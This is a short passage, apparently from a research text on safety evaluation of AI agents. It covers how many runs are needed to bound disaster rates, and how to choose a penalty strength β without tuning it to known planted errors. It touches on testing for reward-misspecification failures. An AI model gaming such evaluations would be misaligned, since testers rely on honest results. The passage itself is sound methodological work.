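In a small world, testers can calculate the exact chance of a disaster from each agent's policy and the world's true dynamics. In larger worlds, they have to count disasters over many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per run, they need about 3,000 runs without a disaster. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 per cent risk and a 2 per cent risk, they need about 2,300 runs for each agent.

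The people who plant the errors should not also set β, because they could tune it to the errors they know about. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward. A designer in the real world would have to choose β before knowing what the errors were.
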